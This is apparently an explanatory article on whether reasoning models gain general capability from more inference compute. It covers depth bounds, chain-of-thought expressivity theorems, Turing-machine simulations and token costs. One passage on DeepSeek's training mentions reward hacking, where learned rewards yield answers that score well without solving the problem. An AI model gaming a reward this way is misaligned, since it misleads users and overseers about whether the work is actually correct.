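# Reasoning models and repeated model calls: whether more inference compute buys general capability, and at what cost

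## From larger networks to repeated model calls

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Until 2024, AI companies improved language models mainly by building larger networks and training them on more text. Reasoning models added a second method, which is to run the trained network many more times on each question. *Inference compute*, or test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses while answering, as opposed to training compute. *Inference scaling* means using more of it to get better answers without changing the model's weights.

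How much capability repeated model calls can add depends on what the network can do in a single run and on what changes when one run's output becomes input to the next.

### One run of the network

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are short pieces of text. A common word may be one token, while a rare word may be split into several. The network turns the tokens into lists of numbers and passes these through a series of layers, each of which applies its own mathematical operations to the previous layer's output. A *forward pass* is one complete run from the input text to a prediction of the next token.

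Within a layer, thousands of operations run in parallel, but a layer cannot start until the one below has finished. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) treated the network as a circuit of simple operations on one or two numbers each, and measured the longest chain in which every operation has to wait for the previous one. Adding 1,024 numbers takes only ten steps by this count, since the circuit can add 512 pairs at once, then 256 pairs of sums, and so on. A very wide layer therefore adds few steps.

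For Gemma 3, a family of Google models with public weights, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the largest is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps. The formula doesn't depend on the difficulty of the question, so a request for the capital of France has the same limit as an equally long request for the best move in a hard chess position. A model can do a lot of work in parallel within that limit, but complexity theorists widely believe that some problems which ordinary programs solve in reasonable time have no shallow circuit of manageable size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give one kind of planning under uncertainty as an example.

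Larger networks raise the allowance of sequential steps slowly. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) estimate the depth of a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as roughly L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network and S is the length of the text. Doubling the width adds only four steps per layer, so a large increase requires more layers. They found no reasoning model with public weights above 17,000 steps, counted slightly differently from the Gemma figures, and little growth in recent years. Developers who wanted more sequential computation got it from inference scaling instead.

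GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is partly a "looped" transformer, according to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*. A block of layers processes its own output several times before the model produces a token, so counting layers understates the work in a pass. Looping raises the bound on that work but doesn't remove it. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

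### Loops inside loops

A forward pass produces one token. To produce a sentence, software appends each new token to the text and runs the network again, in a loop. A *chain of thought* consists of intermediate steps that the model writes this way and then reads back before answering. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that in a standard transformer, results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the written token, so the text serves as a scratch pad. Each further token adds another full pass. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, their upper bound on sequential steps rises from about 4,500 for one pass to about 45 million for a chain of 10,000 tokens. With unlimited tokens and memory, such a loop can be Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation that a computer program can.

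This is only an upper limit. In practice, a chain can drift off course or repeat itself, and an early mistake can invalidate every step that depends on it. The chain must also fit in the *context window*, the text a model can read at one time, which acts as its working memory.

Further loops can be built on top of this one by repeating *model calls*. A model call is one request to a model, which may produce thousands of tokens and so require thousands of forward passes. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by where the extra computation goes. It can all go into a single sequence of text, which is easy to organise, but the model then has to correct any early misconception later in the same sequence. Critique and revision also belongs in this category, as long as only one draft is being revised. The model receives its answer back with a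 criticism, from itself or another source, and writes a new version.

The computation can also go into generating many complete answers. Because sampling is partly random, the same question yields different attempts, and a *verifier* then picks one. The verifier may be a test suite, a proof checker, a majority vote or another model. A third family of methods scores unfinished chains of reasoning, extends the promising ones and abandons the rest.

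With many samples, finding a right answer and recognising it are separate problems. More samples raise *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. Whether the user benefits depends on the verifier, and Hariri and colleagues warn that an imperfect one accepts more false answers as the number of samples grows. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model that entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where each entrant could submit 50 attempts per problem. The system earned 213 points when it used tests and a learned score to choose its 50 from a larger pool, and would have averaged 156 with 50 chosen at random. Allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it reached 362 points, above the gold-medal line, with the contest's grader doing the selection instead of the system.

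The outermost loop is the *agent*, a model that repeatedly uses tools such as a browser or a code interpreter and receives the result of each action as new input. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains that an agent can also give parts of a job to subagents that work in parallel, and can keep reasoning while a tool runs. When a long job overflows the context window, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a summary. The summary can leave out details such as why an attempted fix failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says that in the company's coding tool, Codex, the model can instead keep notes and search its earlier context windows.

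These loops can be nested, so a token budget alone is hard to interpret. A hundred thousand tokens might be one long chain of reasoning, or fifty short answers and a vote. Checking answers also takes compute. Some selection rules compare every pair of answers, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples.

### From prompts to training

The older way to improve a language model was to train a larger one. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and training compute grow. Companies could use this scaling law to plan larger models. In 2022 researchers found that prompting could also improve a finished model's results on arithmetic and other multi-step problems, without changing its weights. Wei and colleagues put worked solutions into the prompt, and Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect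 by adding "Let's think step by step". Both methods are called chain-of-thought prompting. But an ordinary language model still tended to follow a single approach. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with reasoning models, which explore several approaches, check them and go back when one fails.

OpenAI's o1, released on 12 September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model. OpenAI reported that its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. Its results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, help separate the effect of repeated sampling from that of training. According to the appendix of OpenAI's announcement, GPT-4o, the company's ordinary model at the time, solved 9.3% of the problems with one sample each and 13.4% with a vote among 64 samples, a gain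 of about four percentage points (the main text gives its average as 12%). The o1 model solved 74.4% with one sample, 83.3% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. Most of the difference between the two models came from training o1 to use a long chain of thought, though OpenAI did not publish the recipe and the models may have differed in other ways.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company started with a base model that had learned only to predict text and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A simple program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the submitted code against tests, and gave a reward for a correct result. The model also earned a reward for putting its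 reasoning and its answer in separate, marked places, but the reasoning itself was not graded.

The training algorithm then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, ignoring the format reward, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. An update to the weights makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, within limits on how far one update may go. A single correct attempt among 16 would score +3.9, so each correct attempt has more influence on the update when successes are rare. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.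 The method therefore relies on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

DeepSeek-AI repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had asked for longer answers. The bound on a single pass suggests that attempts with more written steps were right more often because they had room for more sequential work and for catching errors, and that the reward therefore reinforced them.

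The resulting model, R1-Zero, remained weak at writing and at open-domain questions, where no simple program can mark the answer. A learned reward model can mark such answers, but DeepSeek-AI did not use one for the reasoning tasks because long training tends to produce answers that score well without solving the problem, a failure known as reward hacking. For the finished R1, DeepSeek-AI added example answers of other kinds and used learned rewards for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round. Marjanović and colleagues found that each problem had a best range of reasoning chain lengths, beyond which R1's accuracy dropped, and that R1 could not keep to a token limit stated in the prompt.

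### Effort settings

Later models come with a control for this. Raschka (2026) reports in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that when OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in three sizes in July 2026, each size had five or six effort settings. OpenAI's current developer guide, which covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, lists seven values from "none" to "max", though few models accept all of them. OpenAI recommends "none" for voice and quick look-ups, "medium" for most work, and "xhigh" only where a developer's own tests show a gain that justifies the expense. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* guide lists five levels for the Claude models, from "low", which skips the chain of thought on simple tasks, to "max", which does not limit its depth.

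None of these settings fixes the number of steps. Anthropic's software writes the effort value into the prompt as soft guidance, and the model produces a long chain, a short one or none, depending on the request. Under OpenAI's settings, an easy question also uses fewer tokens than a hard one at the same level. OpenAI says a response usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which API users don't see but pay for as output. At GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, 500 tokens cost 2.5 cents and 50,000 cost $2.50. Developers can also set a hard cap on output. A run that hits the cap stops, possibly before giving any visible answer, and the developer still pays for the tokens it used.

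Other controls work at other levels. OpenAI's "pro" mode is separate from the effort setting and does more model work on each answer, at the same price per token. According to Raschka, the "Ultra" setting of GPT-5.6 uses an effort level similar to "max" and speeds up the work with four subagents. So "high" may mean different amounts of computation on different models, and a fair comparison has to count tokens, operations or dollars.

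### What "efficient" and "general" mean

With a model's weights fixed, does using more inference compute per task, through longer chains of reasoning, more samples or more calls, raise performance across many kinds of task? And how fast do the number of steps, the compute and the cost grow as performance rises?

"Efficient" has three senses here, and a loop can easily be efficient in one but not another. One sense compares the loop's steps with those of an ordinary algorithm. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes 10,000 products of single digits, plus additions. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion parameters for every token, or about 74 billion operations by the usual rule of two per parameter. If it wrote just one token for each product, the whole multiplication would take about 740 trillion operations. A conventional program needs some tens of thousands. So even if the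 number of written steps grows at the same rate as the algorithm's, each step can still take far more computation. (An agent can avoid this problem by using a calculator.) Drafting a contract has no ordinary algorithm to compare with, so this sense doesn't apply to it.

A larger or better-trained model may reach the same result with less inference compute. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. OpenAI credits work on both pre-training and reinforcement learning, and says that Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps. Minutes are only a rough measure of compute, but the example shows how better training can replace steps that an earlier model had to write out.

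Cost can also be compared with what a person would charge for the same work. The 10,000 tokens of the multiplication would cost fifty cents at Astra's price, while a person with pencil and paper would need most of a day. A method can therefore be cheaper than paying a person even if it is far less efficient than a pocket calculator. This comparison should use the full cost of an acceptable result, including failed attempts and the time someone spends checking.

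"General capability" would require gains beyond mathematics and programming, including in writing, legal analysis and judgements about research, where no program can mark the answer. Without an automatic check, training has no reliable reward, and there is no reliable way to pick the best of many samples at inference. In a comparison run by OpenAI, human trainers preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. Better scores from a newer model don't show that more inference compute improves general capability, because the model's weights have changed too. The gains would also have to last when a model uses far more compute on a task than it did on nearly all its training tasks, which is called *compute extrapolation*. For comparison, DeepSeek's training runs cut off each attempt at 65,536 tokens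 or fewer.

Theorems can establish what a loop of forward passes can compute and in how many steps. Controlled experiments can vary the inference compute while keeping the model fixed. Measurements of deployed systems and case reports on open mathematical problems show what has been achieved in practice with large amounts of inference compute, but the cause of those results is less certain.

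## Theory: why a model in a loop can in principle compute anything

Computer scientists measure what a procedure can compute against the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each state and symbol under the head, a fixed table of rules gives the new state, the symbol to write in the cell, and whether the head moves one cell left, moves one cell right, or stays where it is. The machine runs until it enters a halting state.

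Such a machine can carry out any ordinary computer program, though it may take many more steps. Turing also showed that a single *universal* machine can simulate any other if its tape starts with a description of that machine's rules. A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate any Turing machine, given enough time and memory. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could work out by following fixed rules with unlimited paper. If the thesis is right and a language model in a loop is Turing-complete, then the loop can in principle carry out any task that has a definite procedure.

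### The limit on a single pass

A transformer that has to answer at once, without a chain of thought, is far from Turing-complete. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, place it within a class of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits consist of NOT, AND and OR gates together with majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length. But the number of levels has to stay the same however long the input gets. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed only one or two inputs per operation, which is why their depth bound rose slightly with the length of the text.)

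The usual proof replaces each part of the transformer with an equivalent circuit. In each layer, attention forms weighted averages of numbers from different tokens, and a small network then transforms the result at each position. Majority gates can count, so a few levels of them can compute such an average if the numbers have only about log n digits for an input of n tokens. Each layer therefore becomes a fixed number of levels. The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the text either, so the whole circuit has constant depth.

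Tracking shuffled objects probably lies outside TC⁰. One example is reading a long list of rearrangements of five cups in a row and working out where each cup ends up. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape to write on, can do this by storing the current order and updating it after each shuffle. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that this task is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a number of levels proportional to the logarithm of the input length. (With four cups the task is in TC⁰, because rearrangements of four objects break down into simpler operations that a circuit can handle by counting.) So if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through series of every length and answer immediately.

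The TC⁰ limit concerns handling series of every length, and a network with many layers may still handle quite a long one. A circuit can combine the shuffles in pairs, just as it adds numbers, so a million shuffles take only twenty rounds. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) prove in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton without a chain of thought if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. They also point out that transformers are hard to train on automaton tasks, so when a real model gives the wrong cup after thirty shuffles, the cause may be its training rather than the TC⁰ limit.

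The limit also depends on a conjecture, since nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that it was open whether TC⁰ contains every problem that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time, a class at least as large as NC¹. A proof that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ would have settled that question too. The AI-generated proofs of the following months don't seem to have changed this. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, covers 40 families of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, and none of its headings concerns these two classes. In November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity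 classes.

Conjectures of this sort can fail, though. Under the exponential-time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis when OpenAI proved it false in October 2026, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

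### What chains of different lengths add

A chain of thought removes the TC⁰ limit, but only if it is long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of intermediate tokens. Write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens, and TIME and SPACE for the problems that a Turing machine can solve within a given number of steps or tape cells. Leaving out logarithmic factors in the last bound, their result is:

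- TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))
- CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)
- CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

The first line means that a chain of t tokens can compute anything a Turing machine can compute in t steps. The other two are limits that hold for any weights. A conventional computer can reproduce the chain if it has enough memory to store the tokens, plus a little working memory. The time this takes grows roughly with the square of the chain's length, because each new token may attend to all the earlier ones.

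| Chain length for an input of n tokens | For n = 1,000, ignoring constants | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| Linear | 1,000 | Everything a finite automaton can do, including tracking the five cups, and every linear-time Turing machine |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Also finding out whether one point in a network of one-way links can reach another |
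| Polynomial | A fixed power of 1,000 | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic chain would be roughly a sentence of reasoning about a long document. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any reasoning problem where it would help, and their bound shows that a model with such a chain can do no more than a machine with logarithmic memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a tighter result, which places such models inside TC⁰. A linear chain is long enough for the model to write down the order of the cups after every shuffle. Each forward pass then has only one update to make, which is a shallow computation, and the model can read the result from the text on the next pass.

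P is the class of problems, such as solving systems of linear equations, that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve all the problems in P, and no others. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all the groups. If P ≠ NP, which was still unproved on 3 December 2026, no transformer with a polynomially long chain can solve the general problem of finding such groups of any given size in any network, however it is trained. Conventional computers can't solve it in polynomially many steps either.

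### One token for each step of the machine

To prove the first inclusion, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that simulates a Turing machine. The machine's tape can grow without limit, while the vectors inside the network have a fixed size, so the transformer records the machine's steps instead of storing the tape. For each step, it writes one token containing the machine's new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. These tokens contain enough information to reconstruct any cell of the tape when the machine has to read it.

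A machine that adds one to a binary number needs only two working states. In the state *seek*, it leaves each digit as it is and moves right. When it reaches a blank cell, it changes to the state *carry* and moves left. In *carry*, it turns a 1 into a 0 and moves left again, but if it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 there and halts. Take the input 101, which is five, with the digits in cells 0, 1 and 2 and the head starting on cell 0. The transformer writes six tokens:

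| Token | Head on cell | Symbol there | Where the symbol comes from | Token written: state, symbol, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Input | seek, 1, right |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Input | seek, 0, right |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Input | seek, 1, right |
| 4 | 3 | blank | Never written | carry, blank, left |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Token 3 | carry, 0, left |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | Token 2 | halt, 1, none |

Before writing token 6, for instance, the transformer computes the head's position by adding up the earlier moves. Three moves to the right and two to the left leave the head on cell 1. The transformer then finds the latest token that wrote to cell 1, token 2, and reads the symbol 0 from it. It reads the state, *carry*, from token 5. The last part of the network contains the machine's rule table, which gives "write 1 and halt" for *carry* and 0.

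The transformer then writes out the result by looking up each cell once more. Tokens 2 and 6 both wrote to cell 1, and the later one counts, so the digit is 1. For cell 2, token 5 overrides token 3 and the digit is 0. The output is 110, or six.

The model uses attention to look up what was last written to a cell. Each token has a vector called a key, and the current token also has one called a query. The more closely a token's key matches the query, the more weight that token gets. Attention can only take averages, so it produces the head's position divided by the number of tokens so far. Cell 2 might appear as 2/5 at one token and as 2/9 at another. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a step already present in real transformers, which rescales a vector to a standard length. They form the vector (2/5, 1/5, −2/5, −1/5) at the first token and (2/9, 1/9, −2/9, −1/9) at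 the second, and rescaling makes the two identical. The match between two rescaled vectors is exactly 1 if the cells are the same and less than 1 if they differ. Another term in the match score favours recent tokens, so attention retrieves the latest write to the cell.

The method needs very precise arithmetic. The match is 0.99 between cells 2 and 3, 0.99996 between cells 10 and 11, and 0.999999995 between cells 100 and 101. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware, rounds 0.99996 to 1, and even 32-bit numbers round 0.999999995 to 1, so the network could no longer tell neighbouring cells apart. The proof avoids this by letting the number of digits grow with the length of the run.

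Brösamle and Eckstein's construction works with the low precision that real models use. They write each position in binary, with one coordinate of the vector for each digit, and keep all the network's internal values at −1, 0 or 1. Any two cells then differ in at least one digit, which keeps their scores well apart. From time to time the network writes out the head's full position, and between these points it adds the recent moves one layer at a time. A binary search through the earlier tokens finds the latest write. By their calculation, bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They also wrote a compiler that turns Turing machines into working transformers, and checked the results on randomly chosen machines.

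Here the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the longest run, so doubling the permitted length adds a fixed number of layers. Each network works only up to some maximum length, so none is strictly Turing-complete by itself.

### A fixed model with external memory

Both constructions start from a Turing machine and set the weights to suit it. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans started instead from Flan-U-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google had already trained, and left its weights unchanged. He connected the model to an external memory through a simple controller. The controller fetches a prompt from memory, fills in stored values and sends it to the model. It then searches the reply for fixed patterns that indicate what to store, where to store it and which prompt comes next.

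Schuurmans used this arrangement to simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Such a machine has at most 30 combinations of state and symbol, so he could test the model's response to every one. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, as it does when software picks the most probable token each time, passing these tests proves that the simulation will stay correct however long it runs.

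The controller supplies the unlimited memory and the loop. Schuurmans restricted it to matching and substituting text so that it could not do the computing itself. The model only applies a few dozen fixed rules, which a small lookup table could also do. The experiment therefore proves that the model, memory and loop are computationally universal together, but it gives little information about how much the model's 540 billion parameters add.

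In 2024, Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini removed the separate memory and used the text itself instead. The model reads a few symbols at the front of a long string and adds new ones at the end, and then the window moves forward by one symbol. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that such a scheme, called a lag system, can be universal. Schuurmans and colleagues constructed a universal one with 2,027 rules and wrote a single prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. The software around the model now only moves the window and stores the part of the string outside it. That storage is still essential, because a model with a fixed context window and nothing outside it has a finite number of possible states. It is then a very large finite automaton, as is a laptop without extra storage.

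### From hand-set weights to trained ones

Even some systems with very simple rules are universal, including the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to the number of their neighbours. The *OpenAI Math Collection* also lists a result on universal computation in the forced flow of a fluid. Such systems are not practical tools for work like drafting a contract, so Turing-completeness alone can't explain why language models are useful or show that they will become more useful.

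Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer differs in small ways from standard ones. For example, a token can't attend to itself, and attention gives weight only to the best matches. More importantly, they prove only that suitable weights exist, and they note that this doesn't directly imply that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. The upper limits, in contrast, apply to every set of weights, and so to every trained model that fits the assumptions.

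Theorems about learning are also surprisingly favourable if the training data include the steps. Eran Malach proved in 2023 that even a linear next-token predictor, which is far simpler than a transformer, can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, provided that each training example includes a suitable chain of thought. On this account, much more of the power comes from the written steps than from the network's design. If the examples contain every intermediate result, the model only has to learn how each one follows from those before it, and these single steps can be very simple.

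In 2025 Joshi and colleagues found that the number of examples such learning requires need not grow with the length of the chain, because the same predictor produces every token. They also found that when the learner sees only questions and final answers, searching for the right steps can be computationally intractable even for simple predictors. The training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero was closer to this second case, since it rewarded correct answers and did not grade the reasoning. But R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a great deal of human reasoning, which the worst-case theorems don't take into account.

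Brösamle and Eckstein tested directly whether transformers can learn a search procedure. They had an ordinary program solve about four million hard Sudoku puzzles by trial and backtracking, recorded each of its steps as tokens, and trained small transformers to reproduce these records. A six-layer network learned the procedure for puzzles with shorter records. When they trained it on puzzles needing up to 16,384 tokens, it did badly on many that needed well under that number.

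The two constructions suggest different remedies for this failure. Merrill and Sabharwal's suggests more precise numbers, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic made almost no difference. Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction suggests more layers, and increasing the number from six to eight solved the problem. The experiment covered a single task and a small range of model sizes, so it is weak evidence for their theory in general, but it is still a useful check because it tested a prediction that could have turned out wrong.

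Letting the model summarise gave a more striking result. About every 512 tokens, it wrote down the current state of the search and continued from this summary alone. A 12-layer model trained this way, on puzzles whose solutions took at most 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of 10,000 randomly chosen test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, each of which required between one and nine million tokens, at least 240 times the longest solution in its training data. Solving 92 of these implies at most about one fatal error per ten million tokens.

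So gradient descent can find a procedure that keeps working on runs far longer than those in training, at least when the training data spell out the algorithm and the working state stays small. The model was given the search method, and every puzzle had the same form. General-purpose models learn from much less uniform text, and their errors accumulate much faster over long runs.

### Possible but inefficient

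Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini concluded from their experiment that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its prompt and moving window, is a general-purpose computer. They are right in the sense of the Church–Turing thesis. A fixed number of layers limits what a model can do in one pass but not what it can do in a loop, so it doesn't support the common objection that some kinds of reasoning will always be out of reach for such systems. That objection would need another reason, perhaps that the reasoning follows no definite procedure, that training won't find the procedure, or that running it takes too long.

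The last of these is the most serious, because a universal system can still be useless for nearly everything. Brösamle and Eckstein mention a construction by Jiang and colleagues in which one fixed transformer with standard attention simulates any Turing machine, but the number of tokens grows exponentially with the number of machine steps. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that even polynomially many passes through a large transformer would often be impractical. For an input of n = 1,000 tokens, a chain of n² tokens would cost $50 at GPT-6 Astra's launch price, and one of n³ tokens would cost $50,000.

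A method that Leonid Levin published in 1973 strengthens the objection. It solves any problem whose answers are easy to check, without any knowledge of the subject. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time, and tests everything they produce. If some program of k bits finds the answer in t steps, Levin's method finds it in roughly 2ᵏ × t steps. In one sense no problem-solving method can be more general, and a transformer in a loop could carry it out with the right weights. But if the program is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, the method takes about 10³⁰ times as many steps as the program itself, which is more computation than anyone can do.

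The opposing side can answer that the evidence for inefficiency mostly concerns worst cases. Fortnow is confident that P ≠ NP, but he notes that programs and neural networks could still work well on the problems people care about. An improved growth rate may also save little time in practice. The algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis takes about 2 to the power of n log log n / √(log n) steps for n variables, up to a constant factor in the exponent. With a million variables and logarithms to base 2, that exponent is still about 97% of n before the constant factor is applied.

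Unlike Levin's method, a useful reasoning model has learned from training which steps to try early. In some subjects that may cut the search from 10³⁰ attempts to a handful, while in others it may hardly help, and theorems about Turing-completeness can't be used to tell which subjects are which. The main question is therefore how well the learned guesses hold up on problems unlike those in training. Someone who expects them to transfer widely can treat universality as removing the last obstacle in principle, but a reader who expects them to work only near the training tasks can accept every theorem here and still doubt that more inference compute will produce general capability at an affordable price.

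## Theory: how many steps and how much memory the loop needs

A program that counts from zero to a million takes at least a million steps, but it needs only enough memory to store a 20-digit binary number. Computer scientists therefore measure time and memory separately. Here t is the number of steps a Turing machine runs, and s is the number of tape cells it uses. When a transformer simulates the machine, time corresponds to the total number of tokens the transformer writes, and memory corresponds to the length of its context window.

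Merrill and Sabharwal's construction writes one token per step and never deletes any. Any old token may hold the latest write to some cell, so the context window has to contain the entire run. A computation of a million steps needs a million-token window even if it uses only 20 cells.

### Queues of growing length

In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang (2025) compare this with constructions that need a shorter window. One is their own from earlier that year, which has a fixed number of parameters, fixed precision and a window of about s tokens, but writes about s tokens for each step of the machine. The window works as a queue, in which the model reads the oldest symbol and appends a new one. If the machine's head moves one cell to the left, the symbol it needs has just gone to the back of the queue, so the model has to copy all the other symbols to the back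 before it can read that one again.

Li and Wang's construction of December 2025 reduces this overhead by using many queues. It first splits each tape into two stacks, one for the cells to the left of the head and one for the rest. To move the head, the machine takes the top cell from one stack and puts it on top of the other.

Each stack then occupies several levels of queues, with each level longer than the one above by a fixed factor. For example, ten levels could have lengths 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024. The short queues hold the top of the stack, where the model can reach any symbol within a few tokens, and the long ones hold the symbols further down. When a level fills up, half of its contents move to the next longer level. When it runs empty, it takes symbols back from that level.

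A transfer to or from the longest level takes a few thousand tokens, because the model has to go once around a queue of that length. But the transfer leaves all the shorter levels half full, so at least 512 more stack operations must happen before the next transfer at the longest level. Averaged over those operations, the transfer adds only a few tokens to each, and the same calculation works for the other levels.

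The size of the network limits the number of levels. Each queue needs one attention head to read its front, and each level of a stack uses three queues, two for its contents and one as a buffer during transfers. A machine with k tapes has 2k stacks, so each level takes 6k heads, and a network with K heads across all its layers has room for K/(6k) levels. For a stack to reach length s in that many levels, each level must be s^(6k/K) times as long as the one above. Up to a constant, this is also the number of tokens per machine step, so t steps take t·s^(6k/K) tokens.

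Ignoring constant factors, the table applies these formulas to a machine that runs a million steps in a thousand cells. It includes the method introduced in *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025), which erases finished reasoning. For the newest construction, k is 2 and K is 120, so the exponent is 0.1, and 1,000^0.1 is about 2.

| Construction | Precision | Context window | Total tokens | Window for t = 10⁶, s = 10³ | Tokens for t = 10⁶, s = 10³ |
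|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Grows with log t | Input + t | t | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| Li and Wang, earlier in 2025 | Constant | s | t·s | 10³ | 10⁹ |
| Li and Wang, December 2025 | Constant | s | t·s^(6k/K) | 10³ | 2 × 10⁶ |
| Yang and colleagues | Grows with log t | s | t | 10³ | 10⁶ |

The two-million figure leaves out sizable constants. Each of the ten levels adds at least two tokens per step, which brings the total to 20 million or more. A bigger problem is that each token in this construction records one symbol for each of the 120 queues. Even with only two symbols, there would be 2¹²⁰ possible tokens, or about 10³⁶, while real models have vocabularies of a few hundred thousand. Writing each such token as a series of ordinary ones would make the run even longer.

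However, Li and Wang estimate that modern language models have 1,000 to 10,000 attention heads in total, enough to keep the factor at 2 for any realistic amount of memory. Each head also looks back only a fixed distance, so the time per token doesn't grow with the window. Whether standard training can find such weights is an open question.

An ordinary computer can simulate a Turing machine with a constant number of instructions per step, according to *Beyond Bits* (2026), an introduction to computation over the real numbers. At ten instructions per step, a processor finishes a million steps in a few milliseconds. A language model writing two million tokens at 100 tokens per second would take five and a half hours and cost $100 at GPT-6 Astra's launch price. A billion tokens would take almost four months and cost $50,000. If each token took 74 billion operations, as in DeepSeek's R1, the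 two million tokens would use about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, while the processor would use roughly 10⁷.

### Ordinary programs

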